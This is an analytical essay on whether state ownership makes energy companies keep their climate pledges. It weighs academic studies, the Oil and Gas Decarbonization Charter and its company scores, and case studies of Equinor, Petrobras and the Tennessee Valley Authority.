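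Hsu and colleagues studied only listed companies, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Pemex and Eskom are not in the sample, and Saudi Aramco did not list its shares until December 2019. Carbon Pulse's *32 companies linked to over half of global fossil fuel and cement* (2026) reports that the ten companies linked to the most carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2024 were all fully or majority state-owned.

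This doesn't show that state ownership makes a company pollute more, since a private owner might run the same coal mine just as intensively. But the listed companies are probably the best behaved of the state-owned ones, so a small advantage among them may not extend to the rest.

The data also end in 2017. Energy prices jumped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, giving many companies and governments a strong reason to put cheap and secure fuel ahead of the climate. The study therefore offers little evidence about persistence under that kind of pressure.

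### Do other studies agree?

*Does State Ownership Impact Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR)* (Velte, 2026) reviewed 92 studies and found mixed results. CSR reporting measures what a company publishes, while CSR performance is supposed to measure what it does, though researchers often take performance from ratings like ASSET4's. The table counts the studies Velte names in the two largest groups, which are multi-country comparisons and studies of China.

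| Studies | State-owned firms do better | No clear difference | State-owned firms do worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several countries, performance | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Several countries, reporting | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| China, performance | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| China, reporting | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Velte's own totals for performance across several countries are ten positive and nine unclear. They are probably higher because he counts a study twice if it used a recognised method for separating cause from correlation. On either count, the results are split almost evenly between positive and no clear effect. One of the studies that found no clear effect, Alfgawwas and Aljabr's 2025 study of energy companies in G20 countries, is close to the subject here.

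In the Chinese studies, state-owned companies do better on performance than on reporting, which is surprising because the usual worry is that they write impressive reports and then carry on as before. The pattern may not hold elsewhere. China accounts for 40 of the 92 studies, while only eight are single-country studies of OECD members. Most of the Chinese studies also come from a period when the government was pressing companies to reduce pollution, so they mainly show what happens when the owner wants better conduct.

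Counting studies is a crude method because a large, careful study counts about as much as a small, weak one. Of the 92 studies, 58 used none of the recognised methods for dealing with cause and correlation. A meta-analysis can do better by combining the sizes of the effects, but the ones that cover state ownership mostly deal with reporting:

- **Khlif and colleagues (2017)** found that state ownership went with more social and environmental reporting.
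- **Lagasio and Cucari (2019)** combined 24 studies and found no significant effect on CSR reporting.
- **Singhania and Bhan (2025)** combined 55 studies of ownership and carbon reporting and found a positive effect.
- **Pham (2025), in *Determinants of corporate social responsibility disclosure in emerging markets***, combined 22 studies and found that state ownership was one of the factors that shaped disclosure.

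Velte describes the first three. Together, the four lean towards state-owned companies publishing more, but they leave open whether those companies behave better.

#### Smaller stakes

A government may influence a company without controlling it. Tashman, Birhanu and colleagues (2020), in *When is State Capitalism More Sustainable?*, found that companies with a minority state shareholder had better environmental performance. They argue that such a stake makes a company more dependent on the government and so more responsive to its expectations. *State-owned Shareholders' Participation and Environmental, Social, and Governance Performance of Private Firms* found a similar improvement among private Chinese companies with state shareholders.

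Velte cites a study by Boubakri and colleagues (2019) in which CSR performance rose with the state's ownership share up to a point and then fell. A partial stake may give a company some of the government's public goals while private shareholders still watch what the managers do. But the stake may not cause the better performance. Governments choose which companies to buy stakes in, and a company that wants government contracts may both welcome the state as a shareholder and clean up its factories.

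#### Measured emissions

Emissions data are a better test of conduct than ratings. In *State ownership and cost-effectiveness of environmental policies*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese state-owned companies cut emissions more than private ones in response to government anti-pollution mandates. The state-owned companies mainly invested in pollution controls, while the private ones mainly produced less. This is good evidence that state-owned companies can respond strongly to their government, but because the targets were compulsory, it doesn't show that they would have kept a voluntary promise.

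Other emissions data are less favourable to state ownership. Velte lists a 2018 study of carbon dioxide in China's provinces, by Andersson, Opper and Khalid, among those with a negative result for state ownership. An article on the LSE blog reports that electricity emissions tend to be higher in countries where the state owns more of the industry, and that workers, managers and customers with subsidised power often resist change. In Mexico, for example, the state electricity company tried to back out of agreements with independent producers of renewable energy. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than the Mexican case, because a country with a lot of coal may have both a state power company and high emissions for reasons that go back decades.

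The studies also seem to disagree about how regulation changes the effect of state ownership. Hsu and colleagues found that the advantage of state-owned companies appeared mainly in countries that had not recently strengthened their environmental rules. Tashman and colleagues found that minority state ownership helped most where regulation and social norms favoured the environment. The Conversation's *State-owned energy companies are among the world's most polluting* describes research in which state-owned companies covered by the EU's carbon market had lower emissions than similar ones outside such schemes.

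These findings can both be true. Hsu and colleagues measured the gap between state-owned and private companies, and strict rules can close that gap by forcing private companies to improve. The carbon market research compared state-owned companies with one another. Its explanation is that a government publicly committed to carbon pricing would be embarrassed if its own companies kept polluting, so it pushes them harder. If that is right, a state-owned company's conduct depends partly on its owner's public promises, not only on what the company has signed.

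## How do state oil companies' climate pledges compare with private ones?

In December 2023, at the UN climate summit in Dubai, 50 oil and gas companies signed a climate pledge, the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter. More than 60% of them were national oil companies, so the Charter allows a comparison between state-owned and private companies that promised the same thing. National oil companies score far below large private companies like Shell on what they publish about that promise, and only slightly below smaller private producers. The small gap somewhat understates the difference, because state companies earn many of their points just for having signed.

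### What the Charter asks

Signatories aim to reach net-zero operational emissions by 2050. By 2030 they also aim to cut methane emissions from production to near zero and end routine flaring, which is burning off gas in normal operations because the company cannot use it, sell it or pump it back underground. They agree to publish a 2030 goal for their operational emissions, report on their progress and invest in cleaner energy.

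These commitments were new for many state companies, but several private majors had already made similar ones. Sultan Al Jaber, who led both the summit and Abu Dhabi's national oil company, said in Zawya's *Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter launched to accelerate climate action* that many national oil companies had adopted net-zero targets for 2050 for the first time. OGCI's *New charter will help oil and gas industry advance climate ambitions* says this was the first time that many state-owned companies had publicly backed cuts in their operational emissions. OGCI, a group of 12 large oil companies, supports the Charter and has an interest in its success.

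The Charter's largest omission is emissions from customers burning the oil and gas, which are 80% to 95% of the total, according to Zero Carbon Analytics' *Assessment of the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter* (2023). Suppose a company's operations emit 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide and its customers emit 85. If the company eliminated its operational emissions and doubled its sales, it would meet the Charter's main goal while total emissions rose from 100 tonnes to 170.

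The Charter also has no penalties. Each company draws up its own plan, and the text describes what signatories "aim" to do. The Charter doesn't cover non-routine flaring, such as burning gas in an emergency. In the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2023), the institute's Melanie Robinson called the Charter proof that voluntary commitments would never be ambitious enough, and wanted governments to set policies instead.

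By November 2025 the Charter had 55 signatories, two thirds of them state-owned, according to World Pipelines' *COP30 oil gas decarbonisation charter sustains momentum with annual report launch*. Fifty had submitted data for that year's status report. Oil Review Middle East's *Significant progress reported in oil and gas decarbonisation* reports that 42 had a 2030 goal for operational emissions, so 13 had not yet set the goal that the Charter asks them to publish.

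### A stricter standard for methane

A company can't show that it has cut its methane leaks unless it knows how much it leaks. Many companies estimate this by counting their equipment and multiplying by a standard figure. A company with 1,000 valves might assume that each leaks one kilogram a year and report 1,000 kilograms. If one broken valve leaks 5,000 kilograms, the estimate won't reflect it.

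The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, or OGMP 2.0, tries to replace such estimates with measurements. The UN Environment Programme runs it, and companies can join without signing the Charter. To reach its "Gold Standard", a company must measure methane both at individual sources, such as valves, and across whole sites. It has three years to do this for the assets it operates and five for those its partners operate.

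More than 150 companies had joined by June 2025. Equinor was the only majority state-owned company among the large producers that had reached the Gold Standard. The others included BP, Shell, TotalEnergies and several American companies. But private ownership doesn't guarantee good measurement. In Australia, only 21% of the oil and gas industry met the highest standard of methane reporting, according to The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull ’emergency brake’ on warming* (2026).

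### How the companies scored

*Pledges to Progress 2025* (2025) provides the most useful comparison of state and private companies. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, produced it with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American non-profit. It covers 116 companies that together produce about 80% of the world's oil and gas, including the Charter's signatories and large producers that hadn't signed.

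The assessment has 25 metrics, each worth one point, with half a point for partial success. Six cover whether the company has set targets like the Charter's. Eight cover how it plans to meet them, for example whether it has worked out what each methane reduction would cost. The other eleven cover what it reports, such as how much gas it flares. The scores are based mainly on what companies published in 2024 and do not measure whether emissions had fallen. Of the four tests, they cover joining and reporting but not conduct.

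| Group | Average score out of 25 | Lead over national oil companies |
|---|---|---|
| Equinor, the top scorer | 23 | 15.0 |
| Seven majors | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| 13 state companies with large foreign operations | About 11.2 | About 3.2 |
| All 116 companies | About 9 | About 1 |
| Independents | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| 35 national oil companies | 8.0 | – |

The majors are BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips, Eni, ExxonMobil, Shell and TotalEnergies. Eni is partly state-owned, so the group isn't entirely private. Independents are smaller private producers, such as Occidental Petroleum (Oxy) in the United States and Woodside in Australia.

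Companies were much better at setting targets than at explaining or reporting on them. On average they earned 66% of the points for targets, 21% for disclosure and 18% for plans. Of the 84 companies with a target to end routine flaring by 2030, 27 published no figure for their total flaring.

The 2026 edition covers 113 companies, and the average score rose slightly to 10, according to *Выбросы на ветер* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Коммерсантъ. Equinor was again among the leaders, along with Oxy, Repsol and TotalEnergies. Eighteen companies had published no sustainability report in three years. The table's scores by company type are from the 2025 edition.

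#### Points for signing

Every company that had signed the Charter automatically received all six points for targets, including the roughly 30% that had never repeated those targets in their own publications. Companies outside the Charter averaged two of the six points, so this rule accounts for about four points of the signatories' six-point lead over them.

Signing the Charter was worth six points, so a national oil company that signed and scored the group's average of 8.0 would have earned only two of the other 19. The majors averaged at least 14.4 of those 19. Signing therefore makes the typical state company look more committed than its own reports do.

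### Which private companies make a fair comparison?

The 12.4-point gap between national oil companies and the majors does not isolate the effect of state ownership, because the two groups also differ in other ways. The majors are among the largest listed companies in the world. They operate in dozens of countries, and their shareholders have been asking about climate change for years. Most national oil companies work mainly at home, and many have no outside shareholders.

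Like national oil companies, independents tend to work in only a few countries. But many national oil companies are much larger than the typical independent, and size should help, as it did in the study by Hsu and colleagues. A national oil company that only matches a small Texan producer may be doing worse than expected for its size.

The choice of state companies matters too. The figure of 8.0 leaves out the 13 state companies with large foreign operations. Combining all 48 state companies, and comparing them with the other 68, gives:

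state companies: (35 × 8.0 + 13 × 11.2) ÷ 48 ≈ 8.9

other companies: (116 × 9 − 48 × 8.9) ÷ 68 ≈ 9.1

The published averages are rounded, so the true gap could be a little larger, or the state companies could be ahead, but the difference is probably less than one point. Ownership therefore seems to make almost no difference to the total score.

However, about two thirds of the Charter's signatories are state-owned, so state companies received most of the automatic points. I estimate that without the six target metrics, state companies average about 4 of the remaining 19 points and other companies about 6, or about 5 if the seven majors are left out. These estimates are rough because the Charter and the IEA may classify some companies differently. They suggest that state companies have caught up with private ones in signing pledges but still lag somewhat in publishing plans and results.

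The independents' 0.9-point lead over national oil companies would probably have been wider if four Canadian companies had kept publishing their environmental content. In June 2024 Canada changed its law to require companies to substantiate their environmental claims using internationally recognised methods, and most Canadian oil and gas companies responded by removing their voluntary environmental content from the internet. Arc Resources, Cenovus, CNRL and Suncor then received little or no credit, while Tourmaline, another Canadian company, scored 10.5.

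### Why state companies differ so much from one another

Scores vary widely among state oil companies. Equinor, Petrobras, Colombia's Ecopetrol, Saudi Aramco and Kazakhstan's KMG scored about as well as the majors, while national oil companies from Iraq, Libya, Iran, Russia, Venezuela and Turkmenistan published no sustainability reports.

Some state companies lead on particular questions, so state ownership evidently doesn't prevent a company from disclosing a great deal. Only five of the 116 companies received full marks on six key metrics for methane and flaring, and three of them, Petrobras, Ecopetrol and India's ONGC, are state-controlled. Even Pemex publishes a chart of what each way of cutting emissions would cost.

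Foreign operations are one possible explanation. State companies with large operations abroad scored about 3.2 points more than those that operate mostly at home. This result fits Dau and colleagues' argument about foreign scrutiny better than Hsu and colleagues' findings did, possibly because Hsu and colleagues studied only listed companies, which already have to answer investors' questions. The IEA's sample includes unlisted companies, for which a foreign partner or host government may be the first outsider to ask for emissions data.

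A stock listing probably also matters. All five of the state companies that scored like majors have listed shares. The Saudi state and its investment fund still hold more than 95% of Aramco, which suggests that even a small group of outside shareholders can bring a company under disclosure rules. Listing isn't essential, though. Pemex is unlisted, but it has borrowed heavily from international bond investors. Petroleum Development Oman, another unlisted company that reports its flaring in detail, has Shell and TotalEnergies as minority owners. Both companies have private funding, although private investors don't control them.

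**The home government** may matter most. Norway's state-owned Equinor scored 23, and Aker BP, a private Norwegian producer, was among the five best independents, which averaged 17.9. Both companies scored roughly twice the overall average or more, which is hard to attribute to state ownership because only Equinor is state-owned. By contrast, Iran, Russia and Venezuela have been under Western sanctions, and Libya and Iraq have been through years of conflict. Their national oil companies have few Western investors to reassure and may have more urgent problems than writing a sustainability report.

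IEA, UNEP and EDF caution that companies are probably doing more than they disclose, and list confidentiality, legal restrictions, lack of staff and cultural norms among the reasons they don't disclose more. Some of these reasons probably affect national oil companies more than private ones, since a government may treat data about its oilfields as a state secret. A low score is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check a company's promises than that the company is breaking them.

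### How narrow a pledge can be

Companies that promise "net zero by 2050" can mean very different things. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of climate change, ranks the largest oil and gas companies' targets by how much they cover and how firm they are.

Saudi Aramco came last of 25 companies in the 2023 ranking. Carbon Tracker found that it was the only one to limit its target to assets that it both wholly owned and operated. On a literal reading, Aramco could remove an entire oilfield from the target by selling 1% of it to a partner, without reducing the field's emissions. In 2025, Aramco's *Climate change and the energy transition* still described an ambition to reach net zero "across our wholly-owned operated assets".

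Most of the private majors' climate targets also exclude joint ventures that other companies operate, which produce about half of the oil and gas that the majors own. The majors can at least argue that they don't run those sites, whereas Aramco's wording excludes sites that it runs as well.

Carbon Tracker also objected that Aramco had no baseline for its interim cuts and promised only to reduce emissions relative to a forecast of what they would otherwise have been. A company that emits 100 tonnes today and forecasts 150 tonnes for 2035 could keep a promise to cut 40 tonnes from that forecast by emitting 110 tonnes, more than it emits now.

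Carbon Tracker's ranking accounts for how little Aramco's own pledge covers, but the IEA's scoring doesn't. Because Aramco has signed the Charter, the IEA gave it full marks for its targets, including the metric on assets that its partners operate. Its high score reflects that signature and good disclosure. Anyone using the IEA score alone would think that Aramco's pledge was nearly as strong as Equinor's.

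However, ownership doesn't explain Carbon Tracker's rankings well, because American private companies made pledges about as narrow as those of many state companies. In 2023 it put 16 companies in its lowest tier because their targets, like the Charter's, covered only operational emissions. All 16 were either North American or majority state-owned, including ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips. In a later ranking, Argus Media reports, European companies took seven of the top ten places, and the bottom five were Pemex, Algeria's Sonatrach, Kuwait's KPC, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips.

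Some state companies did better than American ones on climate pledges. According to Sustainable Investor, Carbon Tracker placed Petrobras and China's CNOOC above ExxonMobil in one edition of its ranking. Petrobras had set a limit on its total operational emissions, whereas ExxonMobil had only promised to emit less per barrel, a target it could meet while its total emissions rose.

### What the flares show

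Satellites can detect gas flares, so flaring is one of the few parts of the Charter that outsiders can check without a company's help. The companies in the 2026 assessment reported flaring almost 26 billion cubic metres of gas in 2025. World Bank satellite data put the figure for the same companies at 87 billion, Коммерсантъ reports.

Companies that report nothing add to the satellite total but not to the reported one, so part of the gap comes from missing reports rather than underreporting. National oil companies probably account for much of that part, since they are prominent among the companies that publish no emissions data. But the totals don't show whether state companies that do report are less accurate than private ones.

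Private companies have also flared gas while advertising their progress. In The Examination's *Oil companies say they're ending routine gas flaring* (2026), Will Evans and Ben Elgin used satellite data to examine pledges by companies including ExxonMobil, Occidental and Diamondback. They found flares still burning from Texas to Nigeria, in places where companies had claimed success. Occidental ranked among the leaders in the 2026 assessment, which is a good reason not to treat those scores as a measure of conduct.

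In Nigeria, the national oil company, NNPC, and a private producer, Oando, have both signed the Charter. The country's flaring nevertheless rose by 8% in 2025, according to The Rio Times' *Nigerian Oil Firms Back 2030 Flaring Pledge* (2026). Other companies also produce oil there, so the increase can't be attributed to either signatory. Worldwide, flaring rose for the third year in a row, to 167 billion cubic metres, according to the World Bank's *Global Flaring Rises Three Years in a Row, Undermining Energy Security* (2026). Methane emissions showed no sign of falling either, according to the IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*. The Charter's deadline for both flaring and methane is 2030, so no signatory has formally missed it yet.

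### Did companies that promised less also retreat less?

The European majors made the most ambitious promises, and some of them retreated the furthest. In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% by 2030. It lowered that target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025, when it announced it would spend more on oil and gas. In March 2024 Shell dropped its target of cutting the carbon intensity of the energy it sells by 45% by 2035, and loosened its 2030 target from a 20% cut to between 15% and 20%.

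TotalEnergies could expand production without giving up the kind of promise the Charter contains, because the Charter doesn't mention production. In October 2024 the company set out plans to increase its oil and gas production by about 3% a year until 2030. It remained one of the Charter's main champions and was among the top scorers in the 2026 assessment.

The retreat extended well beyond these companies. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found that more of the world's 50 largest listed companies were weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Most of the retreats had come since 2024, particularly in finance and in oil and gas. The TPI Centre's *Oil and gas companies set to increase production and ignore climate commitments* (2026) found that 11 companies planned to produce 14% more oil and gas in 2030 than in 2024, more than double the growth in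 demand that the IEA projects even if governments adopt no new climate policies.

Few state oil companies had pledged to produce less oil or to cut their customers' emissions, so a count of broken pledges would make them look more reliable than BP. BP no longer has a target for cutting production, but most national oil companies never had one. Shell weakened its pledge about the energy it sells, but it still covers emissions that Aramco's pledge does not cover.

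Aramco's stated climate commitment has been more stable than BP's. It has kept its 2050 goal, but its operational emissions rose from 68.5 million tonnes in 2024 to 72 million in 2025 as Saudi Arabia expanded its gas production, according to OGN's *Aramco manages emissions alongside national gas expansion programme*. Its emissions per barrel also rose, from 9.7 kilograms to 10, moving further from its interim target of 8.6 or lower.

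The Canadian companies retreated in another way, by withdrawing their disclosures when false or unsupported claims became legally riskier. It is therefore hard to know which plans they dropped and which they only stopped describing. Some may have had good evidence for their claims and withdrawn them out of legal caution. But a voluntary statement offers little protection to anyone relying on it if the company will withdraw it once proof might be required.

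A better test of whether state ownership makes pledges last would be to follow state companies that had promised as much as the European majors, but there are very few. The clearest case is Equinor, which had a net-zero goal covering its customers' emissions as well as its own. It too has since scaled back some of its climate ambitions.

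## What happens to a pledge when the government changes its mind?

Equinor weakened several of its climate targets even though the official policy of its owner, the Norwegian government, was still that state-owned companies should set targets in line with the Paris Agreement. In contrast, Petrobras in Brazil and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an American electricity company, changed course under new presidents who openly wanted something different.

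A state that owns a company can change the company's pledge by appointing new directors, voting at a shareholder meeting or issuing a directive. It can also let the managers change it. The behavior of private companies in the same business at the time gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the state.

### Equinor weakens its own targets

The Norwegian state owns 67% of Equinor, and Folketrygdfondet, which manages a state pension fund, owns about another 4%. In 2020 Equinor promised to reach net zero by 2050. It also set nearer-term goals, and expected renewables to make up 4% of the energy it sold by 2026. *Equinor's incredible marketing victory* (Joshi, 2026) puts the actual share at 0.8% and cites a survey in which the Norwegian public put it at 30%.

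The table lists Equinor's main goals in successive versions of its strategy. The 2022 figures come from a comparison by Norsk klimastiftelse (2025), a Norwegian climate foundation. The later figures come mostly from Equinor's *Energy Transition Plan 2025* (2025), which the company revised in February 2026, and from the strategy Equinor (2026) presented to investors that June.

| Goal | 2022 | March 2025 | June 2026 |
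|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable capacity by 2030 | 12–16 gigawatts | 10–12 gigawatts | Dropped |
| Share of investment going to renewables and low-carbon projects by 2030 | More than 50% | Dropped | – |
| Cut in net carbon intensity by 2030 | 20% | 15–20% | 5–15% |
| Cut in net carbon intensity by 2035 | 40% | 30–40% | 15–30% |
| Cut in operational emissions, 2015–2030 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Oil and gas production in 2030, barrels a day | 2.0 million | 2.2 million | 2.3 million |

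Net carbon intensity is emissions per unit of energy sold, including emissions from customers using the product. Equinor can lower it by selling more wind power, without selling any less oil.

Equinor gave commercial reasons for the changes. When it announced the first cuts in February 2025, its chief executive, Anders Opedal, blamed inflation, interest rates, supply chains and uncertain regulation, according to ESG Today's *Equinor Slashes Energy Transition Investment Plans*. In March he added that governments would have less money for the energy transition because they were spending more on defence, as Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Scales Down Climate Ambitions* reports. That reason is political, but it concerns government subsidies rather than an order from the Norwegian state.

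The goals Equinor kept were either well on the way to being met or not due for decades. By the end of 2024 it had cut its operational emissions by 34%, about two thirds of the cut it had pledged for 2030. It also kept its net-zero goal, which nobody can hold it to until 2050. The goals it dropped would have required it to invest billions of dollars in offshore wind within a few years, when wind projects were earning poor returns.

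Equinor still expects to produce more than 20 terawatt hours of electricity in 2030, about four times as much as in 2025, and some of it will come from gas. But its 2.3 million barrels a day of oil and gas would contain roughly 1,400 terawatt hours a year, so electricity would be 1% to 2% of the energy it produces.

### How Norway used its votes

In a 2022 white paper on state ownership, the Norwegian government said it expects its companies to set short- and long-term emissions targets "in line with the Paris Agreement" and to base them on science where possible (Norwegian Government, *New report to the Storting on state ownership*). It repeated this expectation at Equinor's 2023 annual meeting (Storebrand, *Our voting pre-declaration ahead of Equinor AGM*, 2024).

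The same white paper says that the state wants "the highest possible return over time in a sustainable manner" from commercial companies like Equinor. In 2023, when investors lobbied the government to push Equinor harder on climate, the trade minister answered with this phrase, according to Offshore Engineer's *Investors Push Norwegian Gov't over Equinor Climate Planning*. Equinor can pursue both returns and sustainability while wind farms are profitable, but it has to know which comes first once they are not.

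In 2024 a group of Equinor's minority shareholders proposed that the company bring its strategy and spending into line with the Paris Agreement, citing what the state had said a year earlier. The ministry that holds the state's shares helped vote the proposal down, apparently against its own instructions, according to a document hosted by PRI. In 2025 the ministry also opposed a narrower proposal from the Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a shareholder campaign group, and two Nordic pension and insurance companies. It asked the board only to say whether its planned increase in oil and gas production was consistent with the state's expectations.

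At the same meeting, the ministry voted for Equinor's weakened transition plan. In a statement read out by the chair and recorded in Equinor's *Minutes from the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025), the ministry said that the state "understands the company's needs to adapt to changed market conditions" and that the board is responsible for setting strategy. It repeated that long-term value creation should support the goals of the Paris Agreement, but did not say whether the new plan did.

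The vote on the plan was advisory, and its result was never in doubt because the state held about 1.87 billion (80%) of the about 2.34 billion votes cast for or against. The plan won 95.65% of the vote. ACCR's *Not stewardship but abdication* (2025) calculates that 24% of non-state votes opposed the plan and 19% supported the campaigners' own proposal.

Most of the private shareholders who voted backed the weaker plan, so it would still have passed if the state had sold all its shares to investors with similar views. ACCR presents the result as the state blocking the other shareholders, but the state outvoted only a dissenting minority of them. The pattern continued in 2026, when a Greenpeace proposal for absolute cuts, including customers' emissions, won only 16.8% of the non-state votes, according to *Equinor AGM 2026* (2026) from the campaign site Equinor Out.

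Norway's votes alone would have carried ACCR's proposal, which asked only for an explanation and required no new investment. The private dissenters did not have enough votes to change the outcome. The contents page of the Norwegian Government's white paper, *Greener and more active state ownership*, lists a section on following up "significant deviations from the State's expectations", but Norway chose to leave the question to the board rather than use its votes to enforce its expectation.

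Norway could defend that choice as following the OECD's advice to stay out of management. When members of parliament proposed that the state make Equinor cut its emissions by at least 40% by 2030, the reply, in a document from the Norwegian parliament, cited the division between owner and board in company law. Folketrygdfondet took a similar view of the transition plan. A government that overruled Equinor's board on climate could later overrule it to create jobs in a marginal district. But it is normal for a shareholder to ask a board to explain itself, and doing so fits the OECD's advice equally well.

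Money may be another reason. The state's net income from petroleum was about 750 billion kroner in 2024, according to *I lys av klimakrise og energiomstilling, hva bør staten gjøre med eierskapet* (Jortveit, 2025). Its shares in Equinor brought in 66.8 billion of that, or 9%. Most of the rest came from taxes and from the state's direct stakes in oil and gas fields. Norway would therefore have a strong financial interest in oil production even if it owned no part of Equinor.

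Private companies were retreating too. BP abandoned its production cut in the same month that Equinor dropped its investment goal, so Equinor's retreat probably had little to do with who owned it. Still, state ownership did not prevent the retreat, even though the state was a patient owner with a large majority and had put its expectation in writing.

### Petrobras spends more when its owner asks

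Brazil's government holds just over half of the votes at Petrobras but well under half of the shares, because many shares carry no ordinary voting rights. Its main power is to nominate most of the board, which chooses the chief executive and approves a new five-year strategic plan every year.

Under President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in 2019, Petrobras sold refineries and other businesses and concentrated on deepwater oil. It put its biofuel subsidiary up for sale in 2020 and sold its stakes in four wind farms in 2021. The decision was partly commercial, since Petrobras had one of the largest debts in the oil industry and deepwater oil was its most profitable business. ExxonMobil and Chevron were also concentrating on oil, though BP and Shell were then promising to move away from it.

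Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president again in January 2023 and wanted Petrobras to invest more in refineries, ships, fertiliser and cleaner energy in Brazil. He chose Jean Paul Prates, a senator who had promoted offshore wind, as chief executive. The company stopped trying to sell its biofuel business, and its first full plan under Lula more than doubled the low-carbon budget.

| Petrobras plan | Published | President | Total investment | Low-carbon investment | Low-carbon share |
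|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | November 2021 | Bolsonaro | $68 billion | $2.8 billion | 4% |
| 2023–2027 | November 2022 | Bolsonaro | $78 billion | $4.4 billion | 6% |
| 2024–2028 | November 2023 | Lula | $102 billion | $11.5 billion | 11% |
| 2025–2029 | November 2024 | Lula | $111 billion | $16.3 billion | 15% |
| 2026–2030 | November 2025 | Lula | $109 billion | $13 billion | 12% |

The categories changed a little between plans, so small differences in the table may not mean much. The low-carbon figures include money for cutting emissions from Petrobras's own oil production as well as for wind, solar and biofuels.

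Petrobras's budget figures are also only plans. Because the company rewrites its five-year budget every year, it can keep postponing a project without ever cancelling it. If each plan put $2 billion into wind farms in its fifth year, Petrobras could publish ten such plans and never build a turbine. Actual spending would be a better test of conduct, and Petrobras spent far less on renewables in Lula's first two years than one might expect from the headline figures.

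Still, the increase in Petrobras's low-carbon budget is good evidence of the government's influence, because BP and Shell were weakening their climate targets at the same time. All three companies faced the same market, so it is hard to find a commercial reason for Petrobras to move the other way.

The Brazilian government still supported oil production, however. About 70% of Petrobras's 2024–2028 plan went to finding and producing oil and gas, and Lula supported drilling near the mouth of the Amazon, which the environmental regulator finally licensed in October 2025. Lula dismissed Prates in May 2024 after a dispute over dividends and complaints that the company was investing too slowly. The low-carbon budget rose again in the first plan under Prates's successor, Magda Chambriard, with more emphasis on ethanol.

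In November 2025 Petrobras cut that budget by about a fifth, although neither the president nor the chief executive had changed. Oil prices had fallen, and the company was planning for them to stay low. Total investment fell by only about 2%, so low-carbon projects took a disproportionate share of the cut. Lula's support had raised the budget but did not fully protect it once money was tighter.

#### An emissions target that survived both presidents

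Petrobras's main emissions target changed much less than its spending. In 2020, under Bolsonaro, the company said it would cut its operational emissions by 25% between 2015 and 2030. It later raised the target to 30% and kept it there after Lula took office.

Petrobras kept its emissions target under Bolsonaro, who showed little interest in climate policy, but the target required no further cuts, so no president had a reason to attack it. By Petrobras's own figures, its operational emissions had fallen by almost 40% by 2022, partly because it had sold assets. If a company emits 100 tonnes, cuts that to 61 and then promises to emit no more than 70 by 2030, it can increase its emissions by about 15% without breaking the promise.

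Bolsonaro interfered in matters he cared about. Petrobras had four chief executives in his four years as president, and he removed three of them during disputes over fuel prices. The target may have survived because it never conflicted with keeping petrol cheap.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority keeps its coal plants

The United States government owns all of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies electricity to about ten million people in Tennessee and parts of six other states. The president nominates its nine directors and the Senate confirms them. According to Eggers (2026), in *TVA may be 'tripling' down on fossil fuels*, the board sets TVA's prices and is its only regulator. TVA must still follow federal environmental law.

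In 2021 TVA published a plan to cut its carbon emissions to about 80% below their 2005 level by 2035, and said it "aspired" to net zero by 2050. It also planned to close its last coal plants by 2035. Two of the biggest, Kingston and Cumberland, were to close by the end of 2027 and 2028 respectively.

President Joe Biden wanted American electricity to be carbon-free by 2035, well ahead of TVA's schedule. TVA did not adopt that goal. It decided to replace its Kingston and Cumberland coal plants mainly with gas, even though Biden's Environmental Protection Agency criticised its analysis. The board had left the decision on each plant to the chief executive. Managers who say that a faster transition would be unreliable or expensive can apparently resist a government that wants one, at least if the government doesn't replace them.

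In the spring of 2025, President Trump removed three directors whom Biden had appointed, including the chair, which left TVA's board without the five members it needed to make major decisions. The board could not act fully until the Senate confirmed his nominees. In February 2026 the new board voted unanimously to keep the Kingston and Cumberland coal plants open, according to Barnes (2026), in *Years in the making, TVA's long-term energy plan misses the mark*. Barnes works for Appalachian Voices, an environmental group that is suing TVA. She writes that TVA now intends to run coal plants until at least 2039, and that keeping these two open could require investing $636 million at Kingston and $738 million at Cumberland.

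TVA is also going ahead with new gas plants at the same sites. It had justified them as a replacement for coal, but they will now be added to it. In August the board approved a long-term plan that could add up to 26 gigawatts of gas by 2040, whereas the 2024 draft had allowed for 19 gigawatts by 2035. Myers (2026) had reported in July, in *The Tennessee Valley Authority's new draft energy plan moves the public utility*, that TVA was moving further away from renewables. TVA has not needed to renounce its net-zero aspiration, which had no binding steps and has a target date more than two decades away.

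#### Politics or data centres?

The obvious explanation is that Trump supports coal, changed the board and got the decision he wanted. In April 2025 he signed executive orders to help the coal industry. In June 2026 the federal government pledged more than $46 million to keep Cumberland's coal units running, after its own regulators had cited the plant for pollution in 2017 and 2023, according to Space Daily's *The Cumberland Fossil Plant in Tennessee was supposed to be shutting down* (2026).

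The Tennessee Valley Authority's *TVA Board Protects Consumers, Strengthens Reliability Amid Rising Power Demand* (2026) attributes the August decisions to growing demand and presents them as a way to protect customers and keep the supply reliable. Data centres are using much more electricity, and an existing coal plant can run while a company waits years for a new gas turbine. Barnes points out that TVA had previously claimed that keeping the coal plants would threaten reliability and raise customers' costs. TVA could have been honest both times if demand forecasts had changed enough in between, but its new position also matched what the new board wanted.

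Decisions by private companies in neighbouring states partly support TVA's explanation. In January 2025, before Trump removed any TVA directors, Georgia Power proposed to run coal units at two of its plants beyond their planned closing dates because it expected data centres to need a lot of electricity. Duke Energy later proposed to delay several closures in the Carolinas. A privately owned TVA would probably have postponed some closures too.

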